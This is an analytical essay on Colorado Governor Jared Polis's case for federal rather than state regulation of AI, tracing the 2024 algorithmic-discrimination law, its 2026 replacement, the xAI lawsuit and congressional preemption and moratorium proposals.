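# Jared Polis on federal versus state regulation of artificial intelligence

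## Colorado's AI law and the question of who should regulate

Jared Polis, a Democrat, has governed Colorado since January 2019, and his second term ends on January 12, 2027. Before becoming governor, he founded internet companies and served in the US House of Representatives for ten years. In May 2024 he signed Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 Act), the first broad American law on discrimination by artificial intelligence systems. In his signing letter, he asked the federal government to override state laws of that kind. He objects at least as much to who writes such rules as to what they contain, and he had to act on that view in dealing with Colorado's own statute.

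### What the 2024 Act would have required

The law targeted algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defines this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people by age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition includes impact, it can cover a program that never sees applicants' ages but rejects older people at a higher rate, if that result is unlawful. The law's duties applied to "high-risk" systems, which make a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in one. Such decisions concern education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

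The 2024 Act gave developers and deployers separate lists of duties. If a software company sells a program that scores job applications, and a Denver firm with 400 employees uses it to interview only the thirty highest scorers, the software company is the developer and the firm is the deployer.

The developer had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination. It had to give the Denver firm a summary of the training data and describe the program's known limits and how the developer had tested it for bias before the sale. It also had to post a public statement on how it managed these risks. If it learned that the program had probably discriminated somewhere, it had ninety days to tell the state attorney general and every customer it knew of.

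The Denver firm also owed reasonable care, and it had more paperwork. It had to maintain a risk management program based on a recognized framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. It had to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within ninety days of any substantial modification to the AI system. It had to tell applicants about the system before it affected a decision on them. When the firm rejected someone, it had to state its main reasons, how much the score had counted and where the data came from, even if the applicant didn't ask. The applicant could then correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

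A company that did all this was legally presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so the rejected applicant could not sue under it. The National Association of Attorneys General puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation and notes that small deployers were exempt from some of the requirements. Most of these duties applied whether or not the program had ever harmed anyone, and much of the later dispute was about this.

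### From signature to replacement, 2024 to 2026

State Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Democrat, introduced the bill on April 10, 2024. The House passed it 41 to 22 on May 8, and the Senate repassed it 28 to 7 the same day. Polis signed it on May 17 and attached a signing statement, a letter with no legal force in which a governor gives reasons and reservations. The law's duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, which left the legislature about twenty months to change them.

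The legislature first tried to amend the law in the spring of 2025. Senate Bill 25-318, introduced on April 28, would have exempted businesses with less than $10 million in investment and $5 million in revenue, narrowed the definition of algorithmic discrimination and moved the law's start to 2027, according to the Reason Foundation (2025), a libertarian think tank. On May 5 a Senate committee voted 5 to 2 to shelve the bill, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025) lists its sponsor, Rodriguez, as making the motion. Technology companies, consumer advocates and lawmakers had failed to agree on the changes, according to The Colorado Sun's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025).

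Polis then called a special session for August 2025, partly to deal with the AI law. Rodriguez introduced a bill to rewrite the law, and Senator Mark Baisley introduced one to repeal it. Baisley's bill received two of five committee votes on August 21, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-008* (2025). The legislature adopted neither plan and instead moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, leaving its duties unchanged.

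In October 2025 Polis convened a working group of business and consumer interests. It met for about six months, and in March 2026 he released draft language. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), one proposal in the draft would make the developer responsible for discriminatory results when a customer used the product as designed, and the customer responsible if it had altered the product or used it for another purpose.

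On April 9, 2026, before any bill appeared, xAI, the company that makes the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, due process, equal protection and the Commerce Clause, which limits the burdens a state may place on trade between states. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) joined the suit on xAI's side. The 2024 Act's definition of discrimination excluded a company's use of AI solely to widen an applicant pool for diversity or to redress past discrimination. The department argued that this exemption, together with the duty to guard against unintended disparities, made the law itself discriminatory. The National Law Review called the department's move the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under President Trump's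 executive order of December 2025.

Three days later, a magistrate judge granted both sides' request to suspend enforcement. Weiser may not even investigate violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction or within fourteen days after the ruling. The order covers the 2024 Act and any replacement from the same legislative session.

Rodriguez introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 Act), on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1, the House passed it 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The working group helped the bill win such wide margins after two failed attempts in 2025, since Colorado House Democrats (2026) said it would enact many of the group's recommendations. The lawsuit and the approaching June 30 deadline must have helped too. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), Rodriguez said of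 the older law that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead" of his time.

### What the 2026 Act dropped and kept

The 2026 Act uses the term "automated decision-making technology" instead of the older law's high-risk AI. It covers a tool whose output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. The Denver firm's scoring program would fall under either law.

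| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Developer and deployer | None |
| Risk management program, yearly impact assessment | Deployer | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documentation for the deployer | Yes, including bias testing | Yes, without bias testing |
| Notice to the applicant beforehand | Yes | Yes; a prominent public notice is enough |
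| Rights after a rejection | Reasons, correction of data, human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The amendment removed the part of the law meant to prevent discrimination. The remaining provisions mostly let people learn about a decision and contest it. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), lists the removed duties as important safety and testing requirements. The law firm lawyers Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026), count them among the most burdensome parts of the old law. Both descriptions can be true. For the rejected applicant, the practical loss is that the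 Denver firm no longer has to check whether its program screens out, say, older people. An applicant can hardly detect a pattern across thousands of applications from a single rejection letter.

The new law is weaker than the old one only in some respects. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a human reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not default to the program's output. An applicant can have a wrong employment date corrected, but not the score itself. Existing discrimination law still applies, and in a suit under it the court divides fault between developer and deployer, much as Polis's March draft had proposed. A contract clause that shifts the cost of a company's own discrimination onto the other party is void. Marmor and colleagues also point out that the new definition covers simpler software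 than the old one, because the technology no longer has to infer anything. However, the law has broad exemptions for health care and insurance, and its enforcement budget is $46,190, enough for four tenths of one employee.

The 2026 Act applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. Weiser's office published draft rules in August and a revised draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The office had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations."

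The truce in the xAI case may matter more than that statement. Companies will owe duties under the 2026 Act, but the only official with power to enforce them has agreed not to do so until the court rules on a request by xAI for an injunction. The order gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of rules to make that request, and the docket showed none by mid-November. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, instead read the order as setting a June 11 deadline.

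The clause that repeals the 2024 Act takes effect only on January 1, 2027, so on a literal reading the Act's duties began on June 30, 2026. The same truce kept Weiser from enforcing them. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the Act "never implemented" in *A view from DC* (2026). In practice that is right, so there is no record of how the law would have worked.

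### Patchwork, preemption and three kinds of federal action

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan's comparison of the two states illustrates what Polis objects to. Colorado covers a hiring tool that only guides a manager, as long as its output affects the result, while California covers the tool only if it substantially replaces the manager's judgment. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, while Colorado's apply to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. So if a manager at the Denver firm reviews each score along with the application and has authority to override the score, the firm has duties to its Colorado applicants but may have none under California's rules for the same program. People usually call this situation, in which each state has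 its own rules for the same product or activity, a patchwork.

States can reduce a patchwork of laws themselves by matching their rules to one another (harmonization), while Congress can end it through preemption. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict, and Congress may also expressly bar states from legislating on a subject. A president cannot preempt state laws alone, which is why the December 2025 order told federal agencies to challenge them. The xAI suit is not an ordinary preemption case, because it rests on the Constitution rather than a federal AI statute. A victory for xAI could remove Colorado's rules without replacing them with national ones.

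When people say they want Washington to handle AI, they may mean any of three quite different things.

Under a federal standard that replaces state law, Congress writes rules and forbids the states to add to them, as it does for nutrition labels on packaged food. The seller of the hiring program would face the same duties in all fifty states. The Colorado applicant would have whatever rights Congress included, which could be stronger than those in the 2026 Act or much weaker.

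Congress could set a federal minimum that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage, which is $7.25 an hour nationally and higher in Colorado. Applicants everywhere would gain some protection, and Colorado could keep its right to human review. A seller would still have to check the law of each state that had gone further, so a federal minimum would reduce the patchwork of state laws but not eliminate it.

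Under a **moratorium**, Congress would forbid states to make or enforce AI laws for a set number of years, and it would not have to replace them with rules of its own. Companies selling AI systems would no longer face conflicting state laws. Applicants in Colorado would lose the notice, explanation and human review and get nothing in return, though general discrimination law might survive, depending on the wording. Supporters present the ban as a pause that gives Congress time to act. Congress has extended such a pause before. In 1998 it barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, and after several renewals it made the ban permanent in 2016.

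Polis complains both about the cost of fifty different state laws and about consumers' lack of protection. The first complaint supports a federal standard that replaces state law, or a moratorium on state law, but gives little support to a federal minimum that states can exceed. The second supports a federal standard or a minimum, and on its face counts against a moratorium. In 2025 his office told the Reason Foundation that the best course was a strong national policy superseding state law, and that he also supported a moratorium of several years on state law while Congress worked out that policy.

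## Polis's argument for one national set of rules

Polis made both complaints on the day he signed the 2024 Act. He wrote to the legislature that he was signing "with reservations" and hoped the law "furthers the conversation, especially at the national level," according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). His later letters and speeches repeat most of the signing statement's reasoning and add the worry that Colorado will lose technology companies to other states.

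### The signing statement of May 2024

Rodriguez had worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, on matching bills that other states or Congress could copy, according to TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* reports that Connecticut's governor threatened a veto and the bill there died one day before Colorado's passed. Polis's administration had asked Rodriguez to settle for a task force, but he went ahead with the bill, and Colorado ended up with rules that no other state had.

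In the signing statement, quoted in Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*, Polis wrote that a patchwork of state regulation can "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market." He thought that protecting consumers from discrimination "is better considered and applied by the federal government." He argued that Washington could "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators," give companies a level playing field and secure consumers' access to "life-saving and money-saving AI technologies." Press copies of the statement differ slightly, but not in ways that affect the argument. The Colorado Sun (2024), for instance, has "defer competition," which looks like a copying error.

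The word "preempt" commits Polis to more than a federal minimum.

He signed anyway because he thought the law's guardrails, limitations and long timeline were adequate. Earlier that month he had told reporters that the late start left "ample time for any improvements," The Colorado Sun reported. He also wrote that if Congress did not supply "a needed cohesive federal approach," the legislature should work with stakeholders on a bill to amend the act in line with evidence. JD Supra's *Colorado's First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the passage.

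### The steps of the argument

Polis has never set the argument out in order. Pieced together from the signing statement and an open letter of June 13, 2024, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI products cross state lines.
2. Each state law that differs from the others adds a cost of compliance.
3. Small firms bear that cost worst and find it harder to raise capital.
4. Competition and investment suffer.
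5. Consumers lose access to useful products.
6. A federal rule that replaced the state laws would level the field.

Polis assumes the first step of his argument, and few people would dispute it. The company that sells the hiring program presumably sells much the same code in Denver and Dallas.

The second and third steps are strongest where compliance costs are fixed. Learning a state's law and rewriting the documentation to suit it costs about the same whether a company has ten customers there or ten thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs $10,000 per state and ten states have their own laws. The total of $100,000 is 5 percent of annual revenue for a startup that takes in $2 million, but 0.001 percent for a company that takes in $10 billion. The startup might reasonably decide to sell in fewer states, which would leave customers in the states it left out with less choice. Polis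 doesn't make this calculation, but his claim about small firms depends on similar reasoning.

His evidence for the third step is in the June letter, which he signed with Weiser and Rodriguez. Some 200 business leaders had written to the governor about the new law, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* (2024). The three officials replied that many local companies had warned of job losses, barriers to growth and "a diminished capacity to raise capital." This evidence is modest, because the companies were predicting the effects of a law they opposed and the officials gave no figures.

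The companies' complaints are also evidence about the 2024 Act itself rather than about differences between states. They blamed "an overly broad definition of AI" and "proactive disclosure requirements," both features of the Act. A startup that sold only in Colorado would have had the same problems even if no other state had passed an AI law. The officials simply asserted that a multi-state compliance scheme "deters investment and hamstrings small technology firms."

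Most of that cost was still to come in May 2024, when Colorado became the first state with a broad framework. New York City already regulated hiring tools, but the law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado enacts first-in-the-nation comprehensive AI guardrails* (2024) describes the city's law as much narrower than Colorado's. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as the 2026 Act, so this part of the argument is stronger now than when Polis first made it.

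Polis asserts the fourth step, on competition and investment, and the fifth without giving examples, and he names no product that Coloradans would lose. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver startup Thumper.ai, came closer to naming one in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. His company planned to offer general-purpose language models, and he wondered whether it should automatically stop banks from uploading loan applications and employers from uploading resumes. If it had, a small employer in Denver would have lost a tool. But Cerkovnik feared being liable if customers misused his product, and that risk doesn't depend on conflicting state laws either.

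Polis has acted on a similar fear outside AI. In 2025 he vetoed a bill that would have required more safety features in ride-hailing apps because he worried that Uber and Lyft would leave the state, according to Colorado Newsline's *Polis tells Colorado lawmakers to go easy on tech regulations*. The veto is better evidence of what Polis believes than of what companies would do, since companies can threaten to leave without meaning it.

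His office went further that year when it told the Reason Foundation that a patchwork would leave consumers "worse off overall." To support that claim, Polis would have to weigh the products consumers lose against the protection they gain from state laws, which he does not do in the signing statement or the June letter.

The sixth step is nearly true by definition if Congress preempts state law. Polis's further claim, that Washington would protect consumers better, needs an argument. A larger market doesn't guarantee better rules, and he gives no reason to expect them from Congress in particular.

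The free-market think tank R Street Institute makes a historical argument for setting AI policy at the federal level. Its *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* credits the federal policy of the mid-1990s with helping to fuel remarkable growth. That policy largely preempted state and local regulation of computing and online commerce. Polis founded internet companies in that period, so the precedent may seem natural to him. However, the policy regulated lightly as well as uniformly, and its success can't show which of the two mattered more.

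### His separate objection to the content of the law

In the same signing statement, Polis also criticized the content of the 2024 Act. He wrote that laws against discrimination "generally focus on prohibiting intentional discriminatory conduct." The Act instead regulated the outcomes an AI system produced, "regardless of intent," and he wanted legislators to reconsider that choice. He objected that the law "creates a complex compliance regime," with only narrow exceptions for small deployers, and he asked people to consider the effect of a separate discrimination framework for AI alone.

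Polis would have preferred the law to focus on intentional discrimination. The contrast he drew is too sharp, at least for hiring. Since the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, federal employment law has also forbidden some neutral practices that screen out a protected group without a business need.

Polis's objection to a patchwork of state laws is separate from his objections to the content of Colorado's 2024 Act. If Congress had enacted the Act word for word and barred the states from adding to it, the patchwork would be gone, but his objections about intent and complexity would apply equally to the federal law. If all fifty states instead banned only intentional discrimination by AI, each with its own definitions and notices, he would have little objection to the laws' content but would still object strongly to their number.

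The same is true of many industry complaints. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies in the state, pointed out that rejected consumers can't know whether discrimination was the cause, so they could appeal any decision they disliked. A federal right of appeal would have that effect in every state.

Supporters of preemption often object to over-regulation and to differing state rules at the same time. R Street praises Polis for his criticism of over-regulation and his plea to Congress as though they were a single position. In response to the June letter, Doug Johnson of the Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group, asked for national rules "with a relatively lighter regulatory treatment." Congress could grant either half of that request without the other. Polis's argument for a single set of rules applies equally to a strict federal law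 and a lenient one.

### Colorado as a technology hub

The June 2024 letter was partly an advertisement. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez wanted to let "the world know that Colorado is open for business," less than a month after Polis had signed the law that worried the businesses. They promised to work on five revisions:

- narrowing the definition of AI systems to those with the highest risk, in line with federal measures and the rules of states with large technology sectors
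- putting the duties on developers rather than on smaller companies that use AI inside software they buy
- replacing proactive disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact
- making clear that a consumer's right of appeal meant an appeal to the attorney general
- considering other ways to make Colorado the "most welcoming environment for technological innovation while preventing discrimination," especially for young companies

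Only the first revision mentions the rules of other governments. The other four would have made the law less demanding or shifted its burdens, so they address the complaint about the law's content. The fourth would have removed the rejected applicant's right to human review. She could have asked the attorney general to investigate instead, with no guarantee that anyone would reconsider her application. The legislature did not take up this idea in 2026.

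The second revision is hard to reconcile with Polis's concern for startups, because many of them are developers. Eli Wood, founder of the small software company Black Flag Design, had complained that the act could penalize firms like his for bias that came from the open-source AI systems they built on. Moving duties from deployers to developers would not have helped him much. The law firm Covington & Burling wrote in *Colorado and California Continue to Refine AI Legislation as Legislative Sessions Wane* (2024) that Colorado officials had shown no willingness to ease the requirements on developers.

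Polis's aims of a "level playing field across states" and the "most welcoming environment" in the country are also in some tension. A state can be the most welcoming only if others are less so, and a uniform federal law would remove that advantage. The aims are compatible if Polis would prefer a level playing field but thinks Colorado must try to be the most welcoming state until Congress acts. That seems the fairest reading, but it means that some of what he says about competitiveness supports lighter rules in Colorado rather than national ones.

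By the spring of 2025 the officials had not delivered the revisions. Weiser told legislators that the 2024 Act had moved quickly and would have benefited from more reflection and feedback. He warned of "putting our state at a competitive disadvantage in an emerging field" in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025). A Senate committee shelved the bill the same day, May 5. Within hours Polis and five other Democrats sent the legislature a joint letter asking it to delay the 2024 Act until January 2027 and warning against driving business away from Colorado. The Denver Gazette names the others as Weiser, Denver mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen. Three of the six sat in Congress, which alone could pass the national law Polis wanted, but Democrats were in the minority in both chambers.

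The legislature at first granted a shorter delay than the six had requested, but the 2026 Act gave companies roughly the timetable the six wanted, with less demanding requirements.

Polis returned to the subject on May 19, 2026, five days after signing that act, at a review of the legislative session held by the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado Competitive Council. He urged future lawmakers to avoid a "heavy hand" with new technology. "Colorado is a state, and we don't set national policies," he told the business leaders, according to Colorado Newsline. He said it was very difficult when "a small to mid-sized state like Colorado" asserted itself in a way that "cuts us off from opportunity."

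This argument is about bargaining power, and Polis had not made it so plainly in 2024. A software company can hardly give up California's customers, but it might give up Colorado's if complying with the state's rules costs more than its sales there are worth. The argument would hold even if Colorado were the only state with an AI law. It supports caution by Colorado more directly than it supports federal action, since a smaller state could avoid the danger by not going first.

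The main opportunity he had in mind was quantum computing, which uses the behavior of very small particles to work on some problems that ordinary computers can't handle. The federal government designated Colorado as a hub for the industry in 2023, and IonQ recently opened a research facility in Boulder. Polis said the state had "a few thousand jobs" in the field and the most per person of any state, and he predicted that the industry would become enormous. He didn't explain how a law on hiring software or loan decisions would affect a company that builds quantum computers. He may worry about the state's reputation among founders and investors. That would fit his warning the same day about further bills that "would hurt the tech side," but any effect on reputation is hard to measure.

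### Harmonization as the second-best option

If Congress does nothing, Polis would like the states to adopt similar rules. In June 2024 he, Weiser and Rodriguez described the 2024 Act as a signal to Washington that states wanted a national framework, and said they did not want to create one of fifty separate state frameworks. Until then, they wanted "harmony across any regulatory framework adopted by states." They promised to keep Colorado's law consistent with coming rules elsewhere and said they were open to delaying it for that purpose. A delay would give other states time to decide on the rules Colorado wanted to match.

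In 2026 Polis was more specific about which states to match. He told the business leaders, in remarks about technology regulation and consumer labeling rules, that Colorado could certainly adopt things that "California, Texas, or New York have adopted." A company that already complies with California's law would then have little extra to do in Colorado. He warned that the state's own rules were a cost of doing business and also "ultimately very confusing for consumers." The point about confusion was new, and it seems to apply better to product labels than to a notice about a rejected job application, since a person in Colorado would receive that notice under one state's law.

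Colorado could avoid the disadvantages of having different rules, without any help from Congress, by copying a larger state's. But voters in other states would then in effect choose Colorado's rules. For instance, if Colorado had copied California's rules on hiring tools, which have narrower coverage, some Colorado applicants would have lost their notice and explanation.

The large states also disagree. Texas passed an AI law in 2025 that forbids discrimination only when it is intentional, which is close to what Polis asked for in his signing statement. California regulates automated decisions through notices, opt-outs and risk assessments. Colorado can't match both, and whichever state it followed, its legislators would still have to decide how far to hold a company responsible when a program discriminates without anyone intending it.

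## What Polis has asked of Congress, and how consistently

Since 2024, members of Congress have proposed several versions of the national rule Polis wanted, but Congress has passed none of them. His office took a clear position on the 2025 moratorium, but his views on the later proposals are less clear.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

On May 22, 2025, the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending cuts. According to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions*, one provision would have barred states from regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. The last category would have included the Denver firm's hiring program, so Colorado could not have enforced the 2024 Act, and the House bill offered applicants no federal protection to replace it.

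Polis's spokeswoman, Shelby Weiman, said he supported preempting state law "for several years to give Congress time to figure this out." His office added that the preemption would ideally last less than ten years. It gave the Reason Foundation nearly the same sentence and said Polis had wanted a strong national policy "all along." This was evidently a prepared statement from his office. It presumably reflects his view, but it doesn't specify how many years "several" meant or whether he would have preferred a ten-year moratorium to none.

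Less than three weeks earlier, Polis and five other Democrats had asked Colorado's legislature to delay the 2024 Act. They wrote that a delay would let advocates, businesses and "other states" collaborate on a balanced framework. The House bill would have barred states from enforcing any framework they developed together.

Senate rules limit a bill of this kind to budget matters, and the office of Colorado senator John Hickenlooper predicted that those rules would block the moratorium. The Senate instead rejected it by a vote of 99 to 1, according to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order*. President Trump signed the rest of the package on July 4.

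### The executive order of December 2025

Trump tried to get much the same result without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome." The Commerce Department was to list problematic laws, and states with such laws could lose federal broadband money and other grants, according to Fortune (2026).

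Some of Trump's reasoning resembled Polis's. Trump complained that a patchwork of fifty regimes made compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups." He also singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, writing that it might force AI models "to produce false results." Polis's own objection to the ban was that it ignored intent.

Polis replied the next day through a spokesperson, and Colorado Politics quoted the reply as his own words. He blamed Congress, saying "The longer Congress dithers, the more patchwork approach we will see," and asked for a "comprehensive, nationwide regulatory structure that provides important consumer protections while fostering innovation." He was also encouraged by his working group, which was preparing a bill for 2026. In the newspaper's paraphrase, the bill was partly meant to avoid losing the broadband money.

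Neither that article nor Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* quotes Polis for or against the order, although Colorado Politics reported that Democrats had "universally condemned" it, and Attorney General Weiser was threatening to sue. Polis may have thought that only Congress could preempt state law, which would explain why he talked only about Congress, but he didn't say so.

He came closer to an objection a month later, in CPR News' *Polis talks advancements on Colorado agenda amid federal pressure* (2026). Asked about Trump's threats to cut off funds over immigration policy, Polis said such cuts usually had no basis in any law passed by Congress and were "simply something he decided to do." The same reasoning seems to count against the threat to broadband money, but he was not talking about AI. When the interviewer asked about AI, Polis said that discrimination was wrong whether a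 human or an algorithm was responsible and praised the technology as "a great tool," but he didn't mention national rules.

In practice, he responded to the order by continuing to work on replacing the law Trump had attacked. He had wanted to change that law since the day he signed it, so it's hard to know how much difference the threat made.

### The federal proposals of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." As the National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) summarizes the framework, states would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, as well as control of zoning and of their own use of AI. They could not regulate how companies develop AI, punish a developer for a customer's unlawful conduct, or unduly burden the use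 of AI for something that is lawful without it.

The rejected applicant in Denver could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, but her right to an explanation would be less secure. The firm owes her one only because it used software, and a court might count that duty as a burden on using AI for lawful hiring. Polis had asked for a national structure that included "important consumer protections", whereas the White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the applicant might fare very differently under the two.

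Congress had other proposals to choose from. Two days before the framework appeared, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft that would preempt state laws on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. It would also let private individuals sue AI developers over defective design, a right that neither of Colorado's acts gave.

In June a bipartisan group in the House proposed preempting state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Three years fits "several years" better than ten does. But the proposal covered state laws on AI development (GovTech, 2026, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*). Depending on the final wording, it might have left alone most of what Colorado requires of employers and lenders that merely use AI.

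Federal agencies also kept pressing Colorado. The law firm Arnold & Porter summarized its reading of a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed that summer in the title *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that an administration proposal still cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination two months after Polis signed its repeal. The milder law had not ended the dispute with Washington by July.

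By December Congress had moved further from what Polis wanted. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, from Representative Lori Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff and the drafters of a SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws, so each would set a federal minimum and do little for a company that wants one set of rules. Because the proposals concern the most capable models, Colorado's and California's rules on hiring software would also still differ.

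The National Governors Association has also differed from Polis. *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the association called for a federal framework for national risks, with states protecting consumers, workers and children. In his 2024 signing statement, Polis had said that the federal government should protect consumers from AI discrimination.

Polis's view of any of these proposals is unclear. On May 19, two months after the White House published its framework, he told business leaders that Congress takes up many of these arguments "to establish standards for the country." Colorado Newsline's report of the event mentions the framework but includes no comment from him on it. News coverage of his last months in office doesn't seem to include a statement from him on the June draft or the December bills either, though he may have made one that reporters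 didn't pick up.

### Signing the 2024 Act instead of vetoing it

Polis has said since May 2024 that AI rules should be national and has never contradicted that, but his actions have been less consistent. For example, he signed the 2024 Act when he could have vetoed it. The legislature had adjourned nine days earlier, so it could not have overridden a veto.

In Polis's defense, signing the law gave Congress a reason to act, and its late start date gave Colorado's legislature time to fix it. He was betting that someone would fix the law before companies had to comply. Colorado did replace it, but Congress did nothing.

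His veto of a bill on self-driving trucks weakens this defense. House Bill 25-1122, which he vetoed in 2025, would have required a driver in self-driving heavy commercial vehicles. In the legislature, 55 of 65 representatives and 27 of 35 senators had voted for it. He objected in his veto letter that no other state had such a mandate and that the bill would create a "first-in-the-nation prohibition" (quoted in The Sum & Substance's *As autonomous vehicles proliferate, Colorado officials debate the need for more regulation*, 2025). Yet he had signed the 2024 Act, which was also the first of its kind in the nation.

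The two bills differ in that requiring a driver defeats much of the purpose of a driverless truck, while a company could keep using AI under the 2024 Act if it took reasonable care and did the paperwork. Still, a year of trouble over the 2024 Act had probably made Polis warier of going first. That would be a reasonable change of mind, but it doesn't fit easily with his office's use of "all along."

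### From a federal standard to a pause without one

In 2024 Polis asked Congress for a "cohesive federal approach" and wanted the state legislature to improve Colorado's law if Congress did not provide one. A year later his office supported a moratorium that would have prevented Colorado from enforcing the law, even if the legislature had improved it.

The change makes sense if the pause was only a means to a federal standard. State laws become harder to displace once companies have built their compliance around them and agencies have hired staff to enforce them, so there is a case for pausing them early. Coloradans would also have lost little at first, because in May 2025 the 2024 Act was still nine months from taking effect and the applicant did not yet have any rights under it.

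The House bill did not oblige Congress to write a standard. Colorado Politics, citing the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, reported that none of the more than 150 AI bills in the Congress that ended in January 2025 passed. More than 120 were pending in the next Congress by late September. Polis himself complained about this inaction in December. If Congress "dithers" while states are passing laws and companies are demanding relief, it's hard to see why it would work faster once the moratorium had given companies most of the relief they wanted.

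A short pause is easier to defend than a ten-year one, because its expiry would put some pressure on Congress, so it matters that Polis's office never put a number on "several years." The consumer half of his argument is weaker, because during a moratorium consumers would have had neither state nor federal rules specific to AI.

In December 2025 Polis asked only for the standard. Axios wrote that he had "initially supported" a moratorium, which suggests that he no longer did, but that wording is the reporter's, and Axios quotes no retraction.

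### "A model for the rest of the country"

Polis called the 2026 Act "a model for the rest of the country" when he signed it on May 14, according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026). Five days later he told business leaders that Colorado doesn't set national policies.

These remarks are easy enough to reconcile. Other states could copy the 2026 Act as a model, and so could Congress. If other states adopted it, they would reduce the patchwork as surely as if Colorado adopted their laws. Polis may also have meant the negotiations as much as the text, because he went straight on to praise the "thoughtful collaboration" behind the law. The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026) reports that Representative Jennifer Bacon, one of the law's sponsors, said at the signing that the process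 should serve as a model.

But on May 14 Polis presented Colorado's rules as a model for other states, and on May 19 he warned Colorado to be careful about having its own rules, though he said it could adopt those of California, Texas or New York. The 2026 Act doesn't match any of those three states' laws. Governors praise the bills they sign, so one line at a signing shouldn't count for much. But if a state working group could write a model for the country, Polis has less reason to say that the federal government is better placed to protect consumers from AI discrimination.

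### His record on other state AI bills

Polis has had plenty of chances to apply his view to other bills. These are the main ones on AI and automated systems that reached his desk in 2025 and 2026:

| | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Penalties for sharing AI-made intimate images of a person without consent (SB 25-288) | Ban on certain rent-setting algorithms (HB 25-1004); driver required in self-driving commercial vehicles (HB 25-1122) |
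| 2026 | The 2026 Act (SB 26-189); safety rules for chatbots (HB 26-1263); limits on AI in psychotherapy (HB 26-1195); human review when AI recommends that a health insurer deny care (HB 26-1139) | Ban on using personal data to set individual prices and wages (HB 26-1210); driver required in self-driving commercial vehicles (HB 26-1286) |

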